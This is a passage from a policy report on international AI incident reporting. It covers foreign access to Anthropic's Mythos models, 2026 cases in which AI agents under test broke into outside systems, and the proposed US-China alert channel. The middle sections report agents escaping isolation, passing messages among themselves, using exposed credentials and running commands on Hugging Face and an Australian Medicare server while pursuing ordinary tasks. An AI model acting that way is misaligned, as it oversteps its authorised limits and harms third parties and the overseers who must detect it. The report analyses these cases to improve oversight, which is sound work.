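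Any government could read the British institute's summary on its website. There is no public evidence that the institute also gave other Network members its transcripts or a fuller report, though it may have done so confidentially. As far as outsiders can tell, the other members got no more information than the public did.

The other members could not easily run their own tests either. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that in April, Germany's cybersecurity agency was learning about the model from talks with Anthropic but could not test it. In May, a European Commission spokesperson said the Commission had sought access for weeks without success, while OpenAI was sharing its own cybersecurity model with the AI Office, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

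Around the start of June, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in April that he wanted the governments of America's allies to be able to use the technology to defend democracies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) then announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, without naming them.

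Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India, adds 15 other countries* (2026) repeats a Financial Times list of 14 of the countries, and names NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the organisations. Some of the other organisations were companies, such as Samsung, so a listed country's government could not necessarily test the model. Singapore, which led much of the Network's joint testing, is not on the list.

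### When access depends on Washington

Later in June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, on national-security grounds, to suspend access for all foreign nationals. The order shut down the newer Mythos 5 and its more widely available relative, Fable 5. Constantin reports that ENISA lost access to Mythos Preview, while some early users, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept it. It is unclear whether ENISA had run any tests before that, or whether the British institute kept its access.

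Before the end of the month, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026). ENISA did not begin testing Mythos 5 until 10 September, as The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports. Anthropic had released a newer model, Mythos 5.1, nine days earlier, and ENISA did not have it. The public record does not show that the AI Office, the EU's member in the Network, itself received any of these models.

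Britain's better position also proved fragile. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says Anthropic did not give the British institute Mythos 5.1 before release, although comparable American organisations received it. It was reportedly the first major model the institute had missed. British officials feared American AI companies were becoming protectionist, in line with their government. Anthropic gave no public explanation.

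One withheld model doesn't prove a change of policy, and the British government replied that its institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only a week earlier, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. But Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected more such cases because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a worrying precedent and said that the British institute has more capacity overall than CAISI. If he is right, excluding it also hurts the United States, because problems that only the British testers would have found may stay hidden until after release.

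Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and artists' rights, concluded that governments should make independent testing mandatory. That would help with models on general sale, because a government can make testing a condition of selling them in its country. A British law would have done little in this case because, according to eWeek, only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic had no British sales to block.

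## The 2026 break-ins by AI models under test

Testing an AI model can cause an incident. Developers test new models on their own computers before anyone outside sees them, sometimes with safeguards switched off to see everything the models can do. Between July and November 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all disclosed that models had entered real outside systems during such tests or during training.

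Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September. It wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide their actions. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Two OpenAI cases have detailed public timelines, and one involved a foreign government.

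### Hugging Face: warnings from late May, a break-in in July

On 7 May OpenAI began training an experimental model. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) takes this date and most of the later ones from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference on 5 August. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation, but within weeks they had found a way to leave messages for one another, and on 26 May they gained indirect access to the internet. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models leaving their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal system. OpenAI deleted the messages and fixed the flaw the agents had used, but the agents found another flaw and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts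 AI models.

The escapes in May and the outage in July were early warning signs. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of them, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026).

OpenAI also did not realise at first that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. Willison writes that after an internal investigation, OpenAI asked for some credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been, because someone had used them in the attack. Hugging Face knew about an intruder and OpenAI knew about misbehaving agents, but the two were connected only through that exchange.

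The case was public by 22 July. OpenAI published its full account on 26 August, and METR, a non-profit evaluator of AI models, published a separate investigation the same day. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) links to METR's investigation. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it kept for internal use, and a smaller part to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It adds that the guardrails on its released products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

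The model that carried out the break-in was not available to the public and ran without protections that the public version would have had. Reporting rules written for products on the market fit such a case badly. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but Constantin notes that European rules may not cover the internal model, presumably because the company had not released it.

### How Australia learned about the Medicare breach

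In June an OpenAI agent had the harmless research task of finding out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. It was supposed to use published statistics. When it could not find the figure, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website about Australia's national health insurance, run by the agency Services Australia.

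There the model found a way into parts of the service that are closed to the public. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. The company has found no evidence that the model opened any patient's records. *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) calls the incident the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

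On 23 November the Australian government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. The timeline below combines Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on those documents, with the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). Dates are in Australian time. American accounts put the breach on 18 June because of the time difference.

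| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare service | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and report it to the national cyber security centre | 88 |
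| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI told no one outside the company about the breach for at least 29 days after its staff recorded it. California's reporting law allows at most 15 days, but it probably would not have applied because nobody was hurt. During that month, OpenAI published its long account of the Hugging Face case, while the Australian government still did not know that it had been breached.

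Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, but the statement published less than three weeks later said that the model had retrieved some. A short notice in mid-August, with corrections to follow, would have been no less accurate and would have come a month earlier. Kwon came to share this view, and Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) quotes him as saying that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

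OpenAI also sent the email to the wrong place, an address where members of the public can report security flaws, and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep of the inbox and then, as with any tip-off, checked whether the flaw was real. Albanese said at his press conference that both the delay and the manner of the notice were unacceptable. A contact point of the kind the nuclear convention requires would have fixed the problem with the manner of the notice. Stating in the email's subject that an AI agent had already broken in would also have helped.

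The Australian government caused some of the delay itself. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found the timing and method of OpenAI's notice inadequate, but also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks and not for novel incidents like this one. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they did not consider early on what it meant beyond one server. The review calls for technical agencies to pass information to the National Cyber Security Coordinator faster.

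For the first 54 days, OpenAI had evidence of the breach in its logs but had not looked. Even perfect handling from 12 August onwards would not have shortened that delay. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face case had prompted it to review old runs, of which there were billions. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search, which covers runs back to November 2025, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

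Australia learned of the breach only because one company searched its own records and then decided to send an email. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light without that email. Albanese said there had been no notification before 10 September, so no friendly government had passed on a warning either. In 2017, by contrast, Europe could measure a ruthenium cloud for itself while Russia denied having caused it.

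### What changed afterwards

The Australian government set up a taskforce, referred the case to a parliamentary committee and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it promises to work with the country on how developers and governments should identify and disclose such behaviour. The company now says it will notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly. At the hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had looked for similar cases on Australian government systems and found none. He said it would have told the government of any "within a matter of days or sooner" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

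Nobody has tested either promise on a new case abroad. Both companies told the inquiry that they would welcome a mandatory reporting regime. This commits them to little while no rules have been drafted, but it does remove one reason for not drafting them. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including that it consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that covers misaligned behaviour and break-ins by agents. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review creates no duty and sets no start date. Another developer that found a similar breach now would face the same choice OpenAI faced in August, though the wrong decision would be more embarrassing.

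### Eight criteria for an international response

The affected country should obviously hear about a break-in on its own systems. It is harder to say when other countries should hear about it too. Gomez and Machado describe eight criteria for deciding this, which an assessor applies in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Is the incident within scope? Military uses, for example, are not.
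3. Does it meet one of the immediate triggers, such as the theft of model weights or a developer's loss of control over a model? If so, the assessor alerts other countries at once, before anyone has confirmed harm.
4. Should the incident count on its own or as part of a pattern of related events?
5. How severe is the harm, on a scale of five levels?
6. If the harm falls below the severity line, do countries still need to coordinate to stop the problem spreading?
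7. Is there irreversible harm with consequences beyond the country where it happened?
8. If there was no harm, did a near miss reveal a poorly controlled risk that matters to other developers or countries? That is grounds for an alert.

The order matters because the most dangerous cases skip the slow severity assessment, and near misses can still qualify at the end. The following is one reading of how the two OpenAI cases would fare, and other assessors could disagree on several points.

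The Medicare breach clearly meets the first two criteria, but it is probably not an immediate trigger. The third criterion depends on what "loss of control" means. An agent did something its developer had not authorised, and nobody at the company knew for weeks, which sounds like a loss of control. But Gomez and Machado justify the immediate triggers by the short time available to intervene and by the fact that no single actor can see the whole path to the harm. By August the agent had long since finished, so it was too late to intervene.

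Assessed alone, the break-in to the government server scores low on severity, needs no foreign help to contain and has caused no known irreversible harm. It reaches the eighth criterion, which calls for an alert because a model with ordinary instructions broke into the server when it could not find a number. But OpenAI's agents had also affected other Australian sites, and the search went on to find more than 100 affected organisations. If the break-in is assessed as part of that pattern, the sixth criterion would call for coordination, because other governments had reason to check their own systems and needed OpenAI's logs to do it properly. In mid-August only OpenAI could see the pattern, and it was still searching for further cases.

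The Hugging Face break-in more plausibly meets the third criterion. The agents were still active, they used other parties' exposed credentials to get further, and neither company could see both ends of the attack. An assessor who accepts that the trigger was met would still have to decide when. OpenAI saw models leaving their environment at least a month before the break-in, so an alert then would have been an early warning. It is less clear what a foreign government could have done with the alert other than ask OpenAI to stop the test, though that might have been enough to prevent the break-in. It would probably not have protected the Medicare portal, since that agent was doing internet research and did not need to escape its environment.

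Models from four developers broke into outside systems within a few months. In at least the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, the models went beyond the limits their developers intended while pursuing assigned tasks. Gomez and Machado warn that nobody can spot failures shared across companies without common definitions and agreements to pool data. Governments could piece this pattern together only from public disclosures as they came out.

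### Why reporting rules miss incidents

Gomez and Machado compared their criteria with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 and found three features of such rules that lead to under-detection.

Some rules require a report only once harm is confirmed, but the developer may never see the harm, for example when model weights are stolen. In the Medicare breach, OpenAI could see every command its agent had run but could not judge the harm alone, because only Services Australia knew how sensitive the files were and what else was on the server. The developer and the victim have to establish the harm together in such a case, which is a reason to tell the victim early.

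Others apply to single incidents, and so miss harms such as large-scale manipulation that appear only when someone groups related events.

The remaining cause is legal language that staff cannot apply under time pressure. The AI Act requires companies to report an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", and few security engineers could quickly decide whether a model had committed one. Gomez and Machado recommend agreeing beforehand on measurable substitutes for such terms and testing them on real cases.

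The other Australian sites are good test cases for a reporting rule. According to the statement Gibson quotes, OpenAI's agents used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and whether they should have been able to see the results depends on the agency's access policies. At the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, a public mapping tool supplied the credentials, and the system returned job logs and configuration data. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded seems to have been public anyway. A rule about "unlawful access" would lead to long legal arguments over at least two of these cases. A rule based on whether the model used a flaw, or a key nobody had given it, would be quicker to apply. It would cover Medicare and Victoria but probably not New South Wales, and the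 institute would count as a near miss.

When a reporting threshold is worded vaguely, the reporting company in practice decides what meets it. Even the alert channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September has no public definition of a reportable incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### What a low threshold costs

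Responding to the 29 days of silence by requiring an international alert for anything odd would produce mostly false alarms. Real emergencies are rare, so even a good alarm would be set off mostly by the many harmless events it had to screen.

The following figures are invented. Suppose developers examine 100,000 unusual events, of which one in 1,000 is a real emergency. An alarm catches 90% of the emergencies but also sounds for 2% of everything else. It will sound for 90 of the 100 emergencies and for 1,998 of the 99,900 other events. The chance that any given alarm is real is

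$$P(\text{emergency} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.999} \approx 0.043$$

or about 4%. An official who receives these alarms would see roughly 22 false ones for every real one, and would be unusual if she were still reading them carefully by the end of the year.

The table shows what happens if the designers change the alarm. These figures are invented too.

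| Alarm | Emergencies caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| Catches every emergency | 100 | 1,998 | 5% |
| Sounds for only 0.2% of other events | 90 | 200 | 31% |
| Needs a second, independent check that is equally good | 81 | 40 | 67% |

Catching every emergency barely raises the chance that an alarm is real. Cutting false alarms raises it a lot, and adding a second check raises it most, but the second check takes time and misses nine emergencies that the first caught. The 67% figure also assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both rely on the same developer's logs.

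Alerts are better sent in stages because the right response depends on both the chance that the alarm is real and the burden of acting on it. If acting would prevent the whole loss, then at a 4% chance it is worthwhile when the loss would be more than about 23 times the burden. Searching a server's logs for a known pattern can easily meet that test because it takes only a few hours, but blocking a model that a whole country uses probably can't. After the second check, the loss needs to be only about one and a half times the burden, so much more drastic steps become reasonable.

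The sender of a first alert should therefore notify only a small number of contact points, request only checks that take little effort, and state that the alert may be wrong. A wider warning can wait until someone other than the sender has looked at the evidence. Events that fail this second check should stay on file, because some of them will be real emergencies that the check missed. For the immediate triggers, such as stolen weights, waiting for the second check could make the warning too late to be useful, so governments would have to warn without it and accept more false alarms.

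None of this excuses a delay like OpenAI's. The calculation applies to uncertain signals, not to a model's confirmed entry into someone else's server. Notices of confirmed entries would not overwhelm anyone either. More than 100 organisations over a search period of about eleven months is roughly two a week, and each notice would go first to the organisation concerned and its national contact point. Other companies would add their own cases, and more capable agents may push the number up, but Services Australia could have handled one more email in August.

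## The US-China channel for AI incidents

OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia, an American ally, about the Medicare breach. A similar delay between the United States and China could be more dangerous, because a government that finds a rival's AI model in its networks may mistake an accident for an attack. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was operating, and they had published almost nothing about how it would work.

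### Two announcements and two names for the technology

The channel came out of trade talks. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer spent eight hours with Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng at the New York headquarters of JPMorgan Chase. They discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. (Diplomats had held a separate AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but the two governments never announced a second round.)

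President Xi Jinping then came to Washington for a state visit. President Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (Business Standard, 2026). On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Shortly before midnight that day, the White House announced the channel in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China published its own statement on 26 September. The paper was still right in a sense, because each government released its own summary and neither released a signed text. The table uses the wording quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

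| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the term. Neither the Chinese statement nor *Urgent* (2026), the first report of the deal by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses it.

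The two governments probably mean the same thing. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, so an official who did not want to report a break-in by an ordinary model could argue that it was not an "SI incident". Agreeing on a list of reportable events would remove that excuse, whatever the two sides call the technology.

The published texts also dropped the condition that an incident must threaten national security. In November Bessent spoke of "serious incidents" instead, so either the threshold has changed twice in two months or nobody has set one.

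### The Chinese ship and the chatbot

Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, links the channel to a near miss that CNN reported on 18 September. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to process information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot's report included a false claim that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found no basis for the claim. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know of the case.

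Huxiu's argument rests on CNN's story having appeared two days before the talks in New York. That is weak evidence, and neither government has connected the two. It is also unclear how the channel would have helped. The Americans did not know that their AI had made a mistake, so they had nothing to report. They could have asked China about the cargo, but that would have warned the crew if the claim had been true.

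A military line would suit such a case better. In September the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The public statements don't explain how the memorandum would fit with the AI channel. If an AI-controlled drone strayed into the wrong airspace, officers on both sides would need to know which line to use.

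### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. He also warned Americans to have "no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

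Six days later the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. On 19 November Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel.

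Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day he spoke out against global rules that could hold AI back. His opposition to such rules need not conflict with the channel, because an alert does not restrict research. China wants more than a bilateral arrangement and regards the United Nations as the main forum for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

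It is not clear whether the promised dialogue took place. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. Officials may have met without announcing it, since China's commerce ministry announced the September AI talks only four days after they happened. The next obvious occasion for news is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet again.

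### What the public statements leave open

Neither government has named the office that would send and receive alerts, as EconoTimes pointed out in mid-November. Bessent's Treasury has led the talks for the United States, and Huxiu noted in September that nobody on the Chinese side had clearly taken charge of the channel. Finance and trade officials can negotiate an agreement, but they don't normally handle urgent computer intrusions. Tying the channel to trade also exposes it to trade disputes, and the current tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

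*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says negotiators ran out of time in September and left the details for November: which events to report, how soon to report them, and what information to share. It proposes that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.

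Nobody has said whether the government that sends an alert must stop the model, answer questions or hand over logs, or whether the recipient must keep the information secret. Yuyuan Tantian also wants consequences for a government that fails to notify. The nuclear notification convention has no such penalties, and neither country seems likely to accept them.

The same commentary quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thinks his state could build trust with China first while Washington moves slowly. California would probably have to change its law to share incident reports with China, because the law doesn't list any foreign government among those who may receive them.

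### What Washington and Moscow learned from their hotline

Journalists have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", a hotline that was actually a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it that August. They chose written messages because these leave less room for mistranslation and rash remarks. Operators test the line every hour.

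A US-China channel for AI incidents would let one government explain an alarming event before the other draws its own conclusion. The US-Soviet hotline served much the same purpose during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin why the aircraft were flying, so that Soviet forces nearby would not think the United States was joining the war.

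But messages sent over a fast line can still be hostile or false. Two days after the attack on the *Liberty*, Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, though they had just killed the country's leader. Carter publicly called the answer false.

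The hotline left each leader free to decide when to write, but a September 1971 agreement on accidents imposed specific duties. Each side must notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owns the weapon must try to make it harmless. Each side must also notify the other if a warning system detects unidentified objects, or signs of interference with the system itself, and this could lead to war.

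Governments did not always report such events. In November 1979 someone at the American air defence headquarters loaded a training exercise into the live warning system, which then showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers recognised the error within minutes. Brezhnev apparently learned of it from the press and sent Carter an alarmed letter. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported American missiles in flight, which became public only in the 1990s. Both governments had a motive for silence, since a false alarm reveals a weakness in a country's defences. They could also argue that the danger had passed before there was anything to report.

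The Soviet Union did better in October 1986, when it told the United States within about a day that a fire had broken out on a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles near Bermuda. Governments had adopted the nuclear notification convention only a week earlier, and Chernobyl was still a recent embarrassment.

### Why the naval agreement lasted

By the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships were harassing each other at such close range that some collided. Under the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, the two navies promised to keep a safe distance, to stop practising attacks on each other's ships, and to signal their intentions. Naval officers from both sides met every year to review the latest complaints.

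Dangerous encounters became much rarer but did not stop. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed as its own. The agreement covers only the high seas. It lasted because the people who ran it had a professional interest in avoiding collisions and did not have to settle any political dispute first. The equivalent for AI would be a yearly meeting at which engineers from both countries review past incidents.

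In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union opened nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow. Duty officers work there day and night and exchange notices of missile launches in fixed formats, so nobody has to compose a message from scratch during a crisis. Some of these exchanges have continued during the war in Ukraine. In November 2024 Russia notified the United States about half an hour before firing a new ballistic missile at the city of Dnipro.

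The same link has handled cyber incidents since 2013, with less success. In October 2016 the Obama administration reportedly used it to warn Russia against interfering in the American election, but Russia continued to deny that it had interfered. A country that receives a launch notice can check it on its own radar within the hour, whereas a country accused of hacking can simply deny it. AI alerts could resemble either, depending on how much checkable detail they contain.

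A warning also has to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia weeks in advance, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They thought the rocket might be an American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. OpenAI's email to Services Australia went astray in a similar way, though far less was at stake.

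### Calls that China did not answer

On 1 April 2001 an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island without permission. For hours, American officials could not get Chinese leaders to answer their calls, even though the two presidents already had a direct line and their armed forces had signed an agreement on maritime safety in 1998. China held the crew for 11 days, until the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without clearance.

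The American and Chinese defence ministries got a direct telephone link in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, President Joe Biden's Asia adviser, complained that when the Americans used such lines, the calls rang for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused and later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere.

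The balloon also shows how hard it is to convince a rival that something was an accident. China said it was a civilian weather balloon that had blown off course, while the United States called it a surveillance balloon. Both could be partly right, since the wind may have carried a surveillance balloon off its intended course. But China gave no warning as the balloon approached, and by the time it offered an explanation, few Americans were inclined to listen.

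Analysts usually give two reasons for the unanswered calls. Chinese officers need approval from the political leadership before they can say anything important, and the leadership may need time to find out what happened. Chinese officials have also suspected that crisis lines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near China's coast, and so encourage them to come closer.

The first reason would also apply to AI. The second is weaker, because no patrol is involved and a runaway model from either country could damage the other. Still, if Beijing saw the channel as a way for American companies to test dangerous models more freely, it might again have a reason not to answer.

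### A blackout with and without a message

Suppose an American developer is testing an agent, and a configuration mistake connects it to the internet, as happened in Anthropic's tests. The agent breaks into the control system of a Chinese electricity company and switches off several substations. Three million people lose power on a winter night.

If no message comes, Chinese engineers see commands arriving from American servers but cannot tell whether a spy agency, a criminal or a runaway agent is sending them. They find the same intruder at two other electricity companies, which looks like preparation for another attack. By morning, China may have ordered its own hackers to get ready to hit back. American agencies then notice these preparations and, if they still don't know about the agent, take them for an unprovoked threat.

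Now suppose Washington writes to Beijing within an hour. It names the developer, lists the servers the agent has used and the other companies it has entered, and says the developer will shut the agent down at 3.15. The commands stop then. Beijing will be angry and may demand compensation, but its engineers know where to look and its leaders have much less reason to retaliate.

The second message works because China can check it. A bare statement that the blackout was an accident is less useful, since an attacker might say the same. Let *p* be the chance, before any message, that the blackout was an attack. Let *a* be the chance that an attacker would send the message, and *c* the chance that a government would send it after a real accident. Then

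$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{message}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)c}$$

The table starts from an even chance of an attack, and all the figures in it are invented.

| Message | Chance of sending it after an accident | Chance of sending it after an attack | Chance of an attack if it arrives | Chance of an attack if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare denial from a distrusted rival | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
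| Bare denial from a partly trusted rival | 80% | 40% | 33% | 75% |
| Details that the recipient can check | 50% | 5% | 9% | 66% |

China learns nothing from a denial if it believes the United States would deny everything anyway. Details that China can check are the most useful, because an attacker would have to give up its access to the network to send them. But even after a real accident, a government would send such details less often than a simple denial, because it must first get the facts from the developer and may not want to reveal them.

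The effect of a message also depends on how suspicious the recipient already is. Since 2023 the United States has accused a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon of hiding in American power and water networks, which China denies. If a Chinese model caused a blackout in Texas, Washington might initially put the probability of an attack at 80%. The detailed message would then reduce this to 29%, but some advisers would still argue for retaliation.

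As the last column of the table suggests, a working channel could also make an innocent accident look more like an attack. Once a channel exists and the two sides trust it somewhat, silence about an incident becomes suspicious. But the American government might be silent because it doesn't know about the incident. The developer may not have noticed its agent's escape, as in the Medicare case.

The solution is to let the country that was attacked ask about the incident, much as WHO can ask a government about a suspected outbreak. China could send the addresses of the attacking servers and ask whether the agent was American, and Washington could take the addresses to the companies that own the servers. EconoTimes describes Bessent's version of the channel as a way for each side to warn the other about its own models. That version would not clearly cover such questions, but the wording of the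 September statements is broad enough to allow them.

Asking reveals to a rival that the grid is vulnerable and roughly how much the engineers have found out. A government might therefore prefer to investigate alone for a few days, even though a misreading is most likely during that time.

### Whether the channel is worth having

The best argument for the channel is that it does not require good relations, or require either country to reveal how its models work or slow their development. Johnson and Kosygin were backing opposite sides in a war when the hotline proved useful. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on regular contact between officials and on crisis management could make relations more stable than personal diplomacy alone (in the ABC News report).

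Distrust is the most common objection. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) says in its headline that each country sees the other as the problem. According to Huxiu, less than two weeks before the September talks, the American side accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models. China still attended. The accusation makes it harder to share technical details, since either government may suspect that the other wants them for its own developers. But a message about an accident can leave out most of what a competitor would want. For example, it could give server addresses and a shutdown time, which reveal nothing about how to train a model.

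Messages can also give false reassurance. A government might lie, as Brezhnev did about Afghanistan, but mistakes are probably more likely. In the blackout example, the developer might shut down one agent without knowing that another copy was still running, and Chinese engineers might stop searching because Washington had told them the danger was over. An alert should therefore list what the developer has not yet checked, and the recipient should keep searching its own networks after the all-clear.

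## The Paris Call and proposals for a wider alert system

The US-China channel would connect only two governments. On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron held a meeting in Paris and by video to seek much wider cooperation. About 50 people took part, including heads of government and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. The participants produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a voluntary declaration by governments and AI companies on comparable evaluations, shared alerts and protection for whistleblowers.

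### Who has signed

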